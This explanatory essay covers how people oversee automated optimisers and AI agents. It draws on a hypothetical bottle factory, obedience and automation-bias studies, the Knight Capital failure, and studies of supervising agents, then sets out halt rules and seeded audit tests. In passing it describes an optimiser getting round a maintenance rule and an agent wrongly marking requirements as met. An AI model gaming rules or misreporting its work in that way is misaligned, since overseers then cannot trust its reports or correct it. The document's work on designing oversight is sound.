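Later researchers found similar results in less extreme versions. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) stopped for ethical reasons at 150 volts, where the actor first demanded to be let out. Seventy per cent of his participants were prepared to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's equivalent version. In Poland, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017) used only ten shock levels in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, and 90 per cent of their 80 participants reached the last one.

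The meaning of these results is less certain. A 2020 reanalysis of Milgram's records by Perry, Brannigan and colleagues found that people who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. When Burger's experimenter gave his last and bluntest instruction, that the person had no choice, nobody obeyed. Some psychologists conclude that people continue because they accept the purpose of the research, not simply because someone orders them to. But the last instruction isn't a fair test of whether people follow orders, because only those who had already resisted three milder instructions heard it.

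A factory supervisor who doubts a production goal may go along with it and give the excuse that "head office sets the targets". This is partly right, because a supervisor shouldn't replace the company's goal with their own. But the supervisor can pause production and ask about the goal without changing it. Overseers who defer for this reason often express their doubt openly, to a colleague or in the shift log, and then add that the decision is someone else's. An observer can check whether any of those doubts reached the person who could change the goal.

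### Stopping has a visible cost

When a supervisor stops the line, everyone sees the lost production the same day. Any harm from letting it run may not appear until the next stock report, and may never appear if the doubt was mistaken.

Requiring even a little extra work to object seems to deter both good and bad objections. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite in the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence of automation bias. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66. A fuller statistical analysis found no difference in accuracy.

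This trade-off works out differently when one mistake costs far more than the other. Suppose a needless halt costs the factory EUR 10,000, and letting a wrong goal run for 180 days costs the EUR 360,000 worked out earlier. If p is the chance that the goal is wrong, the company should halt when:

> p × 360,000 > (1 − p) × 10,000

The two sides are equal when p is 10,000/370,000, or about 2.7 per cent. Above that level of doubt, halting at the start saves money on average.

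Suppose the company blames the supervisor for the whole cost of a needless halt. But if the goal turns out to be wrong, the production manager and head office take most of the blame, and the supervisor takes a twentieth of it, equivalent to EUR 18,000.

| | Cost of a needless halt | Cost of a wrong goal | Worth halting above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | EUR 10,000 | EUR 360,000 | 2.7% doubt |
| Supervisor | EUR 10,000 | EUR 18,000 | 35.7% doubt |

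A supervisor with 20 per cent doubt expects to bear EUR 3,600 by continuing and EUR 8,000 by halting, so continuing is the sensible personal choice. For the company, the expected cost is EUR 72,000 if the supervisor continues and EUR 8,000 if the supervisor halts. The supervisor has noticed the problem and estimated the risk correctly, but under the company's own rules it is cheaper for the supervisor to continue.

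Real supervisors don't calculate like this, and some would stop the line out of conscience. But the example shows why urging supervisors to be more vigilant might change nothing. When a supervisor's doubt is between 2.7 and 35.7 per cent, the company wants the line stopped, but the supervisor has a reason to keep it running.

This pattern may show up in the stoppage records. If supervisors raise doubts mainly during breaks or planned maintenance, when the line is already idle, the visible cost of stopping it probably deters them at other times.

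### Effort already spent

Once a goal has been pursued for a while, the people who chose it have another reason to continue. Barry Staw called this escalation of commitment and tested it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to act as a company executive and allocate research money between two divisions. Some chose which division to fund, and others read that a previous executive had chosen it. They then learned how the division had performed and divided another $20 million.

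Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. Students who saw the same bad results after someone else had made the choice gave it a little over $9 million. A struggling division may need more money, but this applied equally to both groups, so the difference seems to come from having made the first decision.

This experiment showed people the bad news directly, unlike most automation experiments, so it measures what they did after they had a reason to doubt. But it was a classroom exercise with imaginary money, and nobody risked their career by admitting a mistake.

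By day 90, the factory has lost EUR 180,000 if the goal is wrong, and the warehouse holds 1.8 million unsold bottles. The supervisor cannot recover that money, so only the remaining EUR 180,000 should affect the decision. The company's threshold rises to 10,000/190,000, or about 5.3 per cent, because less remains to be saved, but a supervisor with 20 per cent doubt should still halt.

A halt would now be more embarrassing because it would draw attention to three months of mistaken production, including the day the supervisor first saw the pallets. People in this position tend to argue from the past, for example that the company has come too far to stop. To test for this, an observer could ask people who had no part in the original decision whether they would start the run today, given the stock already in the warehouse. If they regularly say no and the people who approved the run say yes,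 escalation is a likely cause.

### The measure has replaced the purpose

Doubt can also fade because people stop thinking about what a measure was for. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. Managers first use a measure to track a strategy, then act as if the measure were the strategy.

*Lost in Translation* (2012), by Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, reports an experiment in which people whose pay depended on one measure of a strategy were more likely to mistake that measure for the strategy itself than people whose pay depended on several. The same researchers found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) that people who had helped to choose the strategy were less likely to make this mistake.

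These experiments are more relevant to open-ended goals than the annotation task or the puzzles, because they concern what people think they are trying to achieve. The behavior they describe also isn't clearly a case of either missing a problem or ignoring one. A supervisor may once have known that output mattered because it brought in sales, and wondered about the growing stock. After a year of daily output reports and an output bonus, the same supervisor may see a full warehouse as a success.

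An observer can ask a supervisor why the company wants high output. A supervisor who still has the purpose in mind will mention customers or earnings, while one who has forgotten it may say that output is the target. The observer can also ask for an example of output going up while the company ends up worse off. A supervisor who can't think of one is unlikely to recognise it when it happens in the warehouse.

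### Everybody expects somebody else to act

People who doubt a goal can still do nothing because each assumes someone else is checking it. The supervisor may assume the production manager has checked the sales figures, the manager may assume a supervisor would stop the line if the warehouse filled up, and head office may assume both of them are paying attention.

A person who doubts the goal may assume that someone else is dealing with the problem, a pattern psychologists know from emergencies. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, published in 1968, students on an intercom heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the voice cut off, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. An emergency that lasts minutes isn't much like a warehouse that fills over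 months, but a slow problem gives people even more time to make that assumption.

After an accident, the blame may fall on one person even if many people shared responsibility beforehand. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that it often falls on the person nearest to the machine, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish compares this to the way a human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

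The self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is a similar case. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but decided not to charge Uber. The driver was partly to blame because she had been looking at a phone, but investigators also criticised the company's weak safety arrangements, which she didn't control.

Elish argues from case histories, which can't show how often this happens. If it happened in the factory, the supervisor would bear much more than a twentieth of the blame for the surplus. A supervisor who expected this would have a reason to halt the line earlier, but one who expects head office's approval to protect them won't learn otherwise until the line has been running for months.

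The owner can check whether responsibility has become too diffuse by asking the supervisor, the manager and head office separately who would stop the line if stock kept growing. If each names somebody else, probably none of them would stop it.

### When going along is reasonable

Some deference is sensible. If an optimiser has forecast sales accurately for two years, its supervisor has good reason to put a lot of trust in next month's forecast, particularly if the supervisor's own guesses have been poor.

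Researchers measure how far people follow advice like this:

> weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the supervisor expects sales of 80,000 bottles a day, the optimiser forecasts 90,000, and the supervisor settles on 85,000, the supervisor has given the optimiser's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means accepting it completely. When the two estimates are independent and about equally good, a weight near 0.5 is reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average, and a study of family doctors who moved about 54 per cent of the way towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk. By this standard, neither group gave advice too much weight on average.

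The optimiser can have better information about sales than the supervisor, which is a reason to trust it about sales but not about the goal. Its information about what the company wants came from whoever typed "maximise output". The fact that it keeps following that instruction is no evidence that the instruction is right.

The owner has authority over the goal and may know something the supervisor doesn't, such as a contract with a new customer. So the supervisor should take the owner's word seriously, but how much weight it deserves depends on what the owner says. The supervisor can weigh the answer in the same way as an operator's yes. To reduce the doubt from 20 per cent to the company's threshold of 2.7 per cent, the answer has to be nine times as likely if the goal is right as if it is wrong.

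A signed order for the extra bottles would probably meet that standard, but the reply "Head office has approved it" probably wouldn't, because head office might have approved a bad goal too. If the supervisor would hear that reply 90 per cent of the time when the goal is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong, hearing it lowers the doubt only from 20 to about 14 per cent.

Going along is also more reasonable when the supervisor can reverse the result cheaply or will soon learn more. Letting the line run for one more day while the sales office checks its orders risks EUR 2,000, much less than a needless halt would cost.

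### Protecting the authority to stop

A company can give a supervisor the right to stop the line and still punish anyone who uses it. In the factory, how much doubt a supervisor needs before stopping the line depends considerably on how the company treats halts that turn out to have been unnecessary.

| Arrangement, with the supervisor bearing a twentieth of the loss from a wrong goal | Supervisor's cost for a needless halt | Supervisor halts above |
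|---|---|---|
| Full blame for a needless halt | EUR 10,000 | 35.7% doubt |
| A twentieth of the blame | EUR 500 | 2.7% doubt |
| No blame | EUR 0 | Any doubt |
| Full blame, but a cheaper kind of pause | EUR 500 | 2.7% doubt |

The supervisor's interests match the company's when both mistakes carry the same share of blame, however small that share is. If needless halts carried no blame, the supervisor would have a reason to order a halt even at 1 per cent doubt, when it would cost the company an average of EUR 9,900 and save an average of only EUR 3,600.

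A cheaper pause may be easier to arrange. Instead of stopping the line, the supervisor could slow it to 80,000 bottles a day and ask the owner what to do. If that costs EUR 500 when the doubt is mistaken, the supervisor will do it once the doubt reaches 2.7 per cent, even if the company assigns blame as unfairly as before. Similarly, a worker on Toyota's assembly lines who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they can't solve it within a short time.

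Rewards and prompt feedback might help a supervisor who hasn't noticed anything wrong, but protection doesn't. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They still accepted more than half of the assistant's wrong answers, but rejected 42.3 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious.

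The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their participants, without feedback, and the bonus had no effect. Feedback may therefore matter more, though participants may also have thought they had little chance of winning.

An overseer of an open-ended goal gets feedback very slowly. The factory, for example, might not learn for 180 days that the supervisor was right. Practice exercises can provide feedback sooner, such as the "reliance drills" mentioned by Bengio and colleagues, in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too heavily on an AI system. If a supervisor approves a bad schedule planted as a test, they can learn about the mistake that afternoon.

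### Recording a judgement first

Another remedy is to have overseers write down their own view before they see the system's. In a study by Kahn and colleagues, every participant gave an answer, received advice and then saw a reminder of their first answer. Members of the public in that study followed wrong AI advice less than a fifth of the time. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who chose to consult the assistant followed its wrong answers about four-fifths of the time.

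The written answer may not explain the difference, because the experiments differed in many other ways. Shaw and Nave's wrong answers were ones that people found tempting anyway, and their rate covers only people who had asked for help. A proper test would give two groups the same task and advice, and have only one group answer before seeing the advice. Recording a view might also lead people to reject good advice to avoid contradicting themselves.

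Before seeing the optimiser's plan, the supervisor could write down how many bottles a day the company should make this month, how much stock it should hold, and what would justify more. This record would help the company tell whether the supervisor missed a problem or ignored it. If the supervisor writes 80,000 bottles a day and then approves 100,000, the company can ask what changed. If the supervisor had already written 100,000, they probably misunderstood the sales figures or the purpose, and a stronger right to stop the line wouldn't have helped.

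The note about a goal has to cover what the company wants as well as the facts. A supervisor who records only a sales forecast could predict sales exactly and still approve a schedule that ignores the forecast.

### An independent second person

In Milgram's later variations, most people seem to have been willing to act on their doubts once someone else had shown that they could stop. When two actors posing as participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 people continued to the highest shock. When two experimenters gave conflicting instructions, none of the 20 participants continued to the highest shock.

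A second person can also catch what the first one misses. Suppose two people each reject wrong advice 20.2 per cent of the time, as people who consulted the assistant did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If their mistakes are independent, at least one will object 36.3 per cent of the time. With the 42.3 per cent rate from the group that had rewards and feedback, this rises to about two thirds.

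Needless objections also increase. People in the first experiment rejected 7.3 per cent of the assistant's correct answers, so a pair would object to 14.1 per cent of them. In the factory, these extra objections are worth accepting as long as each leads to a minor pause and a question.

As with a second yes, a second person helps less if both people rely on the same reports, so someone from the sales office is a better choice than another supervisor. That person should write down a view before talking to the supervisor, because if each sees the other doing nothing, both may conclude that nothing is wrong.

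Either person should be able to pause the line alone. If both have to agree, a doubter must first persuade a colleague. If each person objected independently at the 20.2 per cent rate, both would object only about 4 per cent of the time.

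## Choosing how closely people supervise an optimiser

The right to pause the line helps only if the supervisor learns of a problem while a pause can still prevent the harm. That depends on how closely the company has people supervise the optimiser. Signing every production order could take up much of the supervisor's week. Reading the half-yearly accounts takes only an afternoon, but they arrive far too late.

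### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A machine makes moment-to-moment adjustments, while a person sets its goal, watches it and steps in when necessary. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described it in a 1978 report on undersea robots, which included a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use.

At level 1, the person does everything. At level 4, the computer suggests an option, and at level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes this within a set time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

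Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when nobody answers. If the factory's supervisor is away from their desk, a level 5 optimiser waits and a level 6 optimiser goes ahead.

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole system, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level. In the factory, a counter might gather the stock figures and the optimiser might choose the schedule, while a worker still sets the line speed by hand. If the worker only copies the speed from the schedule, they provide little protection against a bad goal.

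### Why supervising a machine is hard

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. She was a psychologist writing mainly about industrial plants, and her argument rests on five premises:

- Designers automate what they know how to automate, and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails.
- Taking over requires practised skill and knowledge of the process, and both fade without use.
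- It also requires a picture of what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time to build. People who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get it.
- Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
- The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than a person, so a person can't check in real time whether each decision is right.

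Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves people with a task that only someone actively controlling the process could do. The most successful systems may also need the most spending on training, because their supervisors rarely get to practise.

Not every premise applies to the bottle factory. An operator there can take over just by slowing the line to 80,000 bottles a day, which requires little skill. An alarm can replace a person who would get bored watching the stock level, although Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm stops working. She also dismisses the old remedy of making operators write down the readings, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

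The last premise is harder to answer. Bainbridge thought a person could at most judge whether the computer's decisions were acceptable overall, and doubted they could do even that if their judgement was weaker than the computer's. This seems too pessimistic for the factory. The supervisor can't tell whether a schedule is the best of thousands, but can see that the warehouse is filling with bottles nobody ordered. Checking results takes less expertise than checking decisions, but it only helps if the results appear before the harm becomes serious.

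### What more automation does to performance

Onnasch and colleagues tested some of these claims in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated a coefficient for how closely people's results followed that ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the results rose with automation.

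| Measure | Link with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload people reported | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine work, but people did worse when they suddenly lost it. The link between automation and workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The drawbacks seemed most likely to appear when a system went from analysing information to choosing actions. An optimiser that sets its own schedule is already choosing actions.

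Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Those four show no consistent pattern. Only one, with air traffic controllers, has a figure for performance after a breakdown, and it is zero. In their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, more automation improved awareness and made no difference to routine performance or workload.

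The trade-off may well be real for people with a few hours' training, but these results are weak evidence of what experienced staff will do. The experiments also studied automation that broke down, whereas an optimiser with a bad goal keeps working, so its supervisor has no breakdown to react to.

Jamieson and Skraaning go further and question whether levels of automation help designers at all. They cite several airlines that started with fixed levels but dropped them, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that don't form a single scale. The levels are still a useful vocabulary, but an owner can't look up the right one in a table.

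### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a newer scale based on what the user does. They treat autonomy as a choice developers make separately from how capable the agent is, so a very capable agent can still consult its user before every step.

In their first role, an "operator" plans the work and calls on the agent for help, which is a bigger job than giving a system its goal.

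| User's role | Control the agent must offer | How it could work in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans, and the agent acts only on request or with approval | The manager writes the schedule and asks for a sales forecast |
| Collaborator | Either side can hand over work, and both can see progress | The manager and the optimiser each draft part of the schedule, and the manager can edit all of it |
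| Consultant | The agent can ask for detailed feedback | The optimiser runs the schedule and asks whether a full reserve matters more than machine wear |
| Approver | The agent seeks approval for consequential actions, under conditions the user can set | The optimiser asks only before it changes a maintenance stop |
| Observer | An emergency off switch | The manager reads the logs and can shut everything down |

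Sheridan and Verplank's scale mostly concerns who makes a given decision. Feng and colleagues also consider whether the user can correct the agent's work partway through. A user acting as a collaborator can take over the work, a consultant can only request changes, and an observer can only stop the agent completely. The observer's lack of other options is a serious drawback when the goal is open-ended, because a supervisor with a mild doubt needs a way to correct the agent without stopping it.

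Approvers may end up approving by reflex, as many users of coding agents do. Feng and colleagues leave open how to prevent this, and they haven't tested their proposed framework on users.

They also suggest measuring an agent's autonomy by the least human help it needs to reach a set success rate. An agent that succeeds alone counts as fully autonomous. This measure doesn't show how much supervision would catch an agent that succeeds in a harmful way, which the owner of an open-ended goal needs to know. An optimiser told to maximise output would pass without any help, even if it caused harm in the process.

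### Comparing the time to harm with the time to intervene

A better starting point than a level is the speed at which things can go wrong. The owner decides how large a loss would count as serious, works out how soon the system could cause it, and subtracts the time people need to step in:

> margin = time to serious harm − (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

If the margin is comfortably positive, people can supervise over the loop by reviewing results at intervals. If it is positive but small, somebody should be on the loop, with an alarm and permission to pause the system before they know the cause. If the margin is negative, people can't be the safeguard, so the owner needs an automatic limit.

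Bainbridge sorted plant failures in a similar way. She recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. People can handle the shutdown if they can safely take several minutes to work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, they can gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. She thought a plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable.

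Suppose the factory's owner considers a loss of EUR 60,000 serious. Under "maximise output", with sales at 80,000 bottles a day, the surplus costs EUR 2,000 a day, so the loss reaches EUR 60,000 on day 30. If someone counts the stock every week, a surplus can go unnoticed for seven days. The manager may then need three days to check with the sales office and one more to change the schedule.

| Situation | Time to serious harm | Time to notice, understand and act | Margin |
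|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sales, weekly count | 30 days | 7 + 3 + 1 = 11 days | 19 days |
| Normal sales, half-yearly accounts | 30 days | 180 + 3 + 1 = 184 days | −154 days |
| No sales at all, weekly count | 6 days | 7 + 3 + 1 = 11 days | −5 days |

With normal sales, nobody needs to watch the factory line all day. A count every 26 days would be just frequent enough, though the owner should count more often to allow for holidays and late reports. The person reading the count must also know what the figure should be, or a problem will go unnoticed until someone compares the two.

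One optimiser may need several kinds of supervision at once. If customers stop buying, full production loses EUR 10,000 a day, so a weekly count is too slow. The automatic stock limit in the revised goal deals with this case, and the owner can still rely on weekly reviews for the slower problem.

Once a system has completed an irreversible action, such as crushing returned bottles, it is too late to prevent any harm. A person therefore has to approve the action beforehand, or the system must be unable to take it, even if everything else about the system is slow.

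The last consideration is workload. If the optimiser adjusts the line speed 60 times a day and the supervisor needs five minutes to check each change, the checks take five hours. The supervisor will probably start approving changes unread well before the end of a shift. Checking one daily schedule for 20 minutes would leave time to look at the warehouse. Watching isn't necessarily restful either. Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled 41 studies of partly automated driving, with 1,482 participants, and found no significant difference in mental workload.

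### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Automated trading can cause large losses faster than the people supervising it can step in. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

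The cause was a software fault, not a badly chosen goal. Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function that split a customer's order into smaller ones. The function had once stopped when the smaller orders added up to the customer's total, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not retested the rest. When 212 customer orders reached the server, the function kept sending smaller orders because it could no longer detect when it had finished.

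Knight had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they took longer to understand it because that account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen gave no automatic warnings, didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the old function started running on those as well.

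The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Over the 45 minutes, Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion, bought and sold combined. At that average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. More attentive staff could have reduced the loss considerably, but only an automatic block could have enforced the limit.

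People could still have helped before and after that second. The SEC found that a check of the installation by a second technician could have prevented the event, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without that guidance, they looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. In a case like this, people should disconnect the system before they investigate.

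Knight also had a warning the previous October, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks.

### Loosening supervision in stages

Google's data centres are a more encouraging example. Cooling servers takes a lot of electricity, and "use as little energy as possible" is an open-ended goal. Without limits, an optimiser could easily meet it by letting the servers overheat.

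In 2016, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent. At that stage, the system made recommendations and staff decided whether to carry them out. Some of the advice was new to them, such as spreading the cooling work over more machines instead of fewer. But checking and applying every recommendation took too much effort, and staff asked whether the system could do more by itself.

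By August 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of different actions and chose those that would use the least energy within safety limits. It discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. The rest had to fall within limits set by staff and then pass a separate check by the data centre's local control system.

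Staff could turn off AI control at any time, and the cooling system would return to its ordinary rules. This was much less disruptive than an emergency stop because the servers stayed cool. The factory can similarly slow its line to 80,000 bottles. The companies also kept the AI within a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for safety.

Google and DeepMind reported savings of 12 per cent when direct control began and about 30 per cent some months later. In 2022, their researchers reported that a related system saved about 9 and 13 per cent in live trials at two commercial sites. Two engineers from the original project co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control systems for industrial plants.

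These are the companies' own figures, and they are hard to compare because the sites and baselines differ. Other owners can learn more from the order in which Google made its changes. Google saw how the system's advice turned out before letting it act, and added automatic checks when it removed the human approvals. A company that removes approvals simply because staff find them tedious leaves out these safeguards.

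### What people notice when they check on agents

Software agents are harder to supervise than a cooling system because they can do many different things, few of which have a simple safe limit like a temperature range. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied this at Microsoft Research with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

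In the first study, people used the agent's existing display, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The researchers then tried other ways of summarising a finished task. People identified 39 per cent of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent when shown a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed and the numbers were small. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

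The third study compared the original display with a new one built around requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display seems to have helped people find errors faster, but the study had so few people that the interval for that effect includes zero. The change in accuracy is too small to mean much. The rise in false confidence is more worrying, though also uncertain. The researchers suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement contributed. The tick appeared even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

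A factory display could go wrong in the same way if its tick for "maintenance completed" came from the optimiser's schedule.

People in the last two studies reviewed finished work, whereas Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on people working with a live agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

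Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and would mean moving from in the loop to on the loop. But people who approve each step have less need to interrupt, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start. The figures also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

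Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a person could easily have watched most turns in full. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Forty-five minutes is longer than Bainbridge thought anyone could pay attention to a quiet display.

The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. These questions help, but they can't replace an outside check, because an optimiser that is certain of the wrong goal won't ask.

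In separate data on customers' own agents, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer. The figures also rely on Claude's classification of the data and leave out checks that customers carried out elsewhere, which Anthropic couldn't see. Still, if people supervise harder work less, an owner should check that they aren't doing so just because supervising it is tiresome.

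### What to watch, when to halt and when to reconfirm the goal

The measure in the goal is especially unreliable on its own, because the optimiser is already working to make it look good. In the factory, the supervisor should also follow sales, hand-counted stock, machine wear and returned bottles.

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing problem by compensating for it until it no longer can. Under the revised goal, the optimiser keeps stock at or below 160,000 bottles. Once the reserve is full and sales are at 80,000 a day, the line runs about 80 per cent of the time. If sales fall to 50,000, it runs half the time, but the stock gauge still reads about 160,000. Someone who watches only the gauge won't notice that sales have fallen by more than a third, so the display should also show how long the line stands idle.

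The owner should write down the halt conditions before the line starts, with a figure for each and the name of the person or controller that acts on it. Otherwise people will argue about whether the situation is serious enough to justify a halt while it gets worse.

| What happens | What to do at once | Does the goal need a new yes? |
|---|---|---|
| Stock reaches 160,000 | A separate controller stops the line | No, the limit is working as planned |
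| The hand count and the stock counter differ by more than 10,000 bottles | The supervisor halts the line and has the counter checked | No, if the counter was simply faulty |
| The mechanics haven't confirmed a planned maintenance stop | The supervisor halts the line until they do the work | Yes, if the optimiser found a way round the rule |
| Sales stay below 70,000 a day for a week | The supervisor slows the line to match orders | Yes, because the manager approved the goal on a different forecast |
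| The company installs a stronger optimiser or gives it new permissions | The old version and permissions stay in place for now | Yes, after new tests |

The figures of 10,000 and 70,000 are only starting points. People will ignore alarms that go off every day for no good reason, and if the alarms never go off, the owner should check whether they work.

After a halt, the company has to decide whether the cause was a fault or a bad goal. If the system failed to do what the goal required, as at Knight, engineers can repair it and restart it with the same goal. If the system did what the goal required and the company dislikes the result, repairing the system won't help, and the line should stay slow or stopped until someone who sees the sales figures has confirmed a new goal.

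The revised goal expires after 30 days, even if nothing has gone wrong. The manager should renew it only if, after looking at the latest sales and stock figures, they would set the same goal today.

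## Checking that the oversight works, and what the law requires

Suppose an auditor visits the bottle factory after six months. The company has named the shift supervisor as overseer, fitted a stop button and kept a renewal form signed by the production manager for each month. It could have all of these even if nobody had looked closely at the optimiser since the first day.

### What an overseer needs

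An overseer must know what the system is doing, understand what that means, have enough time to respond, and have the authority and willingness to intervene. If any of these is missing, the others may not help. For example, the Uber safety driver in Arizona could brake at any time, but according to The Parliament Magazine, the car didn't alert her to take over until 0.2 seconds before the collision.

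The auditor can check each condition with a record and a test.

| Condition | Record to ask for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The figures the supervisor sees, and when each one arrives | Enter a surplus in a copy of the system and time how long it takes to appear on the supervisor's screen |
| Understanding | The supervisor's own note of what the company wants and where the optimiser is weak | Describe a new situation and compare the schedule the supervisor predicts with the one the optimiser produces |
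| Time | A log of when each schedule appeared and when the supervisor approved it | Time a careful reader on the same schedules |
| Authority | The written right to stop the line, and the supervisor's login permissions | Have the supervisor stop the line without warning |
| Willingness | Past halts, and what happened afterwards to the people who ordered them | Plant a bad schedule on a day when orders are late |

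Sometimes the log is enough to show whether a supervisor is reviewing the schedules. If a careful reader needs 20 minutes for a daily schedule and the supervisor approves each one after 40 seconds, the supervisor isn't reading them.

The auditor should follow the stop test until the last bottle leaves the line. The button may work but stop only one of two machines, or a manager may phone within a minute and order the supervisor to restart.

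### Why the approval rate isn't enough

Companies often know how many of a system's proposals their staff approve. Suppose the optimiser has produced 1,000 schedules, 20 of them bad.

| Supervisor | Approval rate | Bad schedules stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 of 20 |
| Rejects 20 schedules at random | 98% | Probably none |
| Rejects only the bad schedules | 98% | 20 of 20 |

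A supervisor who rejects only the bad schedules can have the same approval rate as one who rejects schedules at random. If the optimiser makes no mistakes, a good supervisor will approve everything, and so will one who never checks. The auditor therefore needs to know which schedules were bad, and the company usually doesn't know this for the ones its supervisor approved.

### Planting mistakes

In a seeded test, the auditor plants known mistakes among the ordinary work and counts how many the overseer stops. Airport security services do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener reports them.

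In the factory, the auditor and the owner first agree on a secret list of bad schedules. The schedules appear on the supervisor's usual screen, but the line's control software blocks them from running. If the test uses false stock readings, a second person has to watch the real ones.

The auditor can plant wrong goals as well. For example, one month's renewal form could leave out the stock limit of 160,000 bottles or go back to "maximise output". If the manager signs it, the form goes to the auditor instead of the optimiser.

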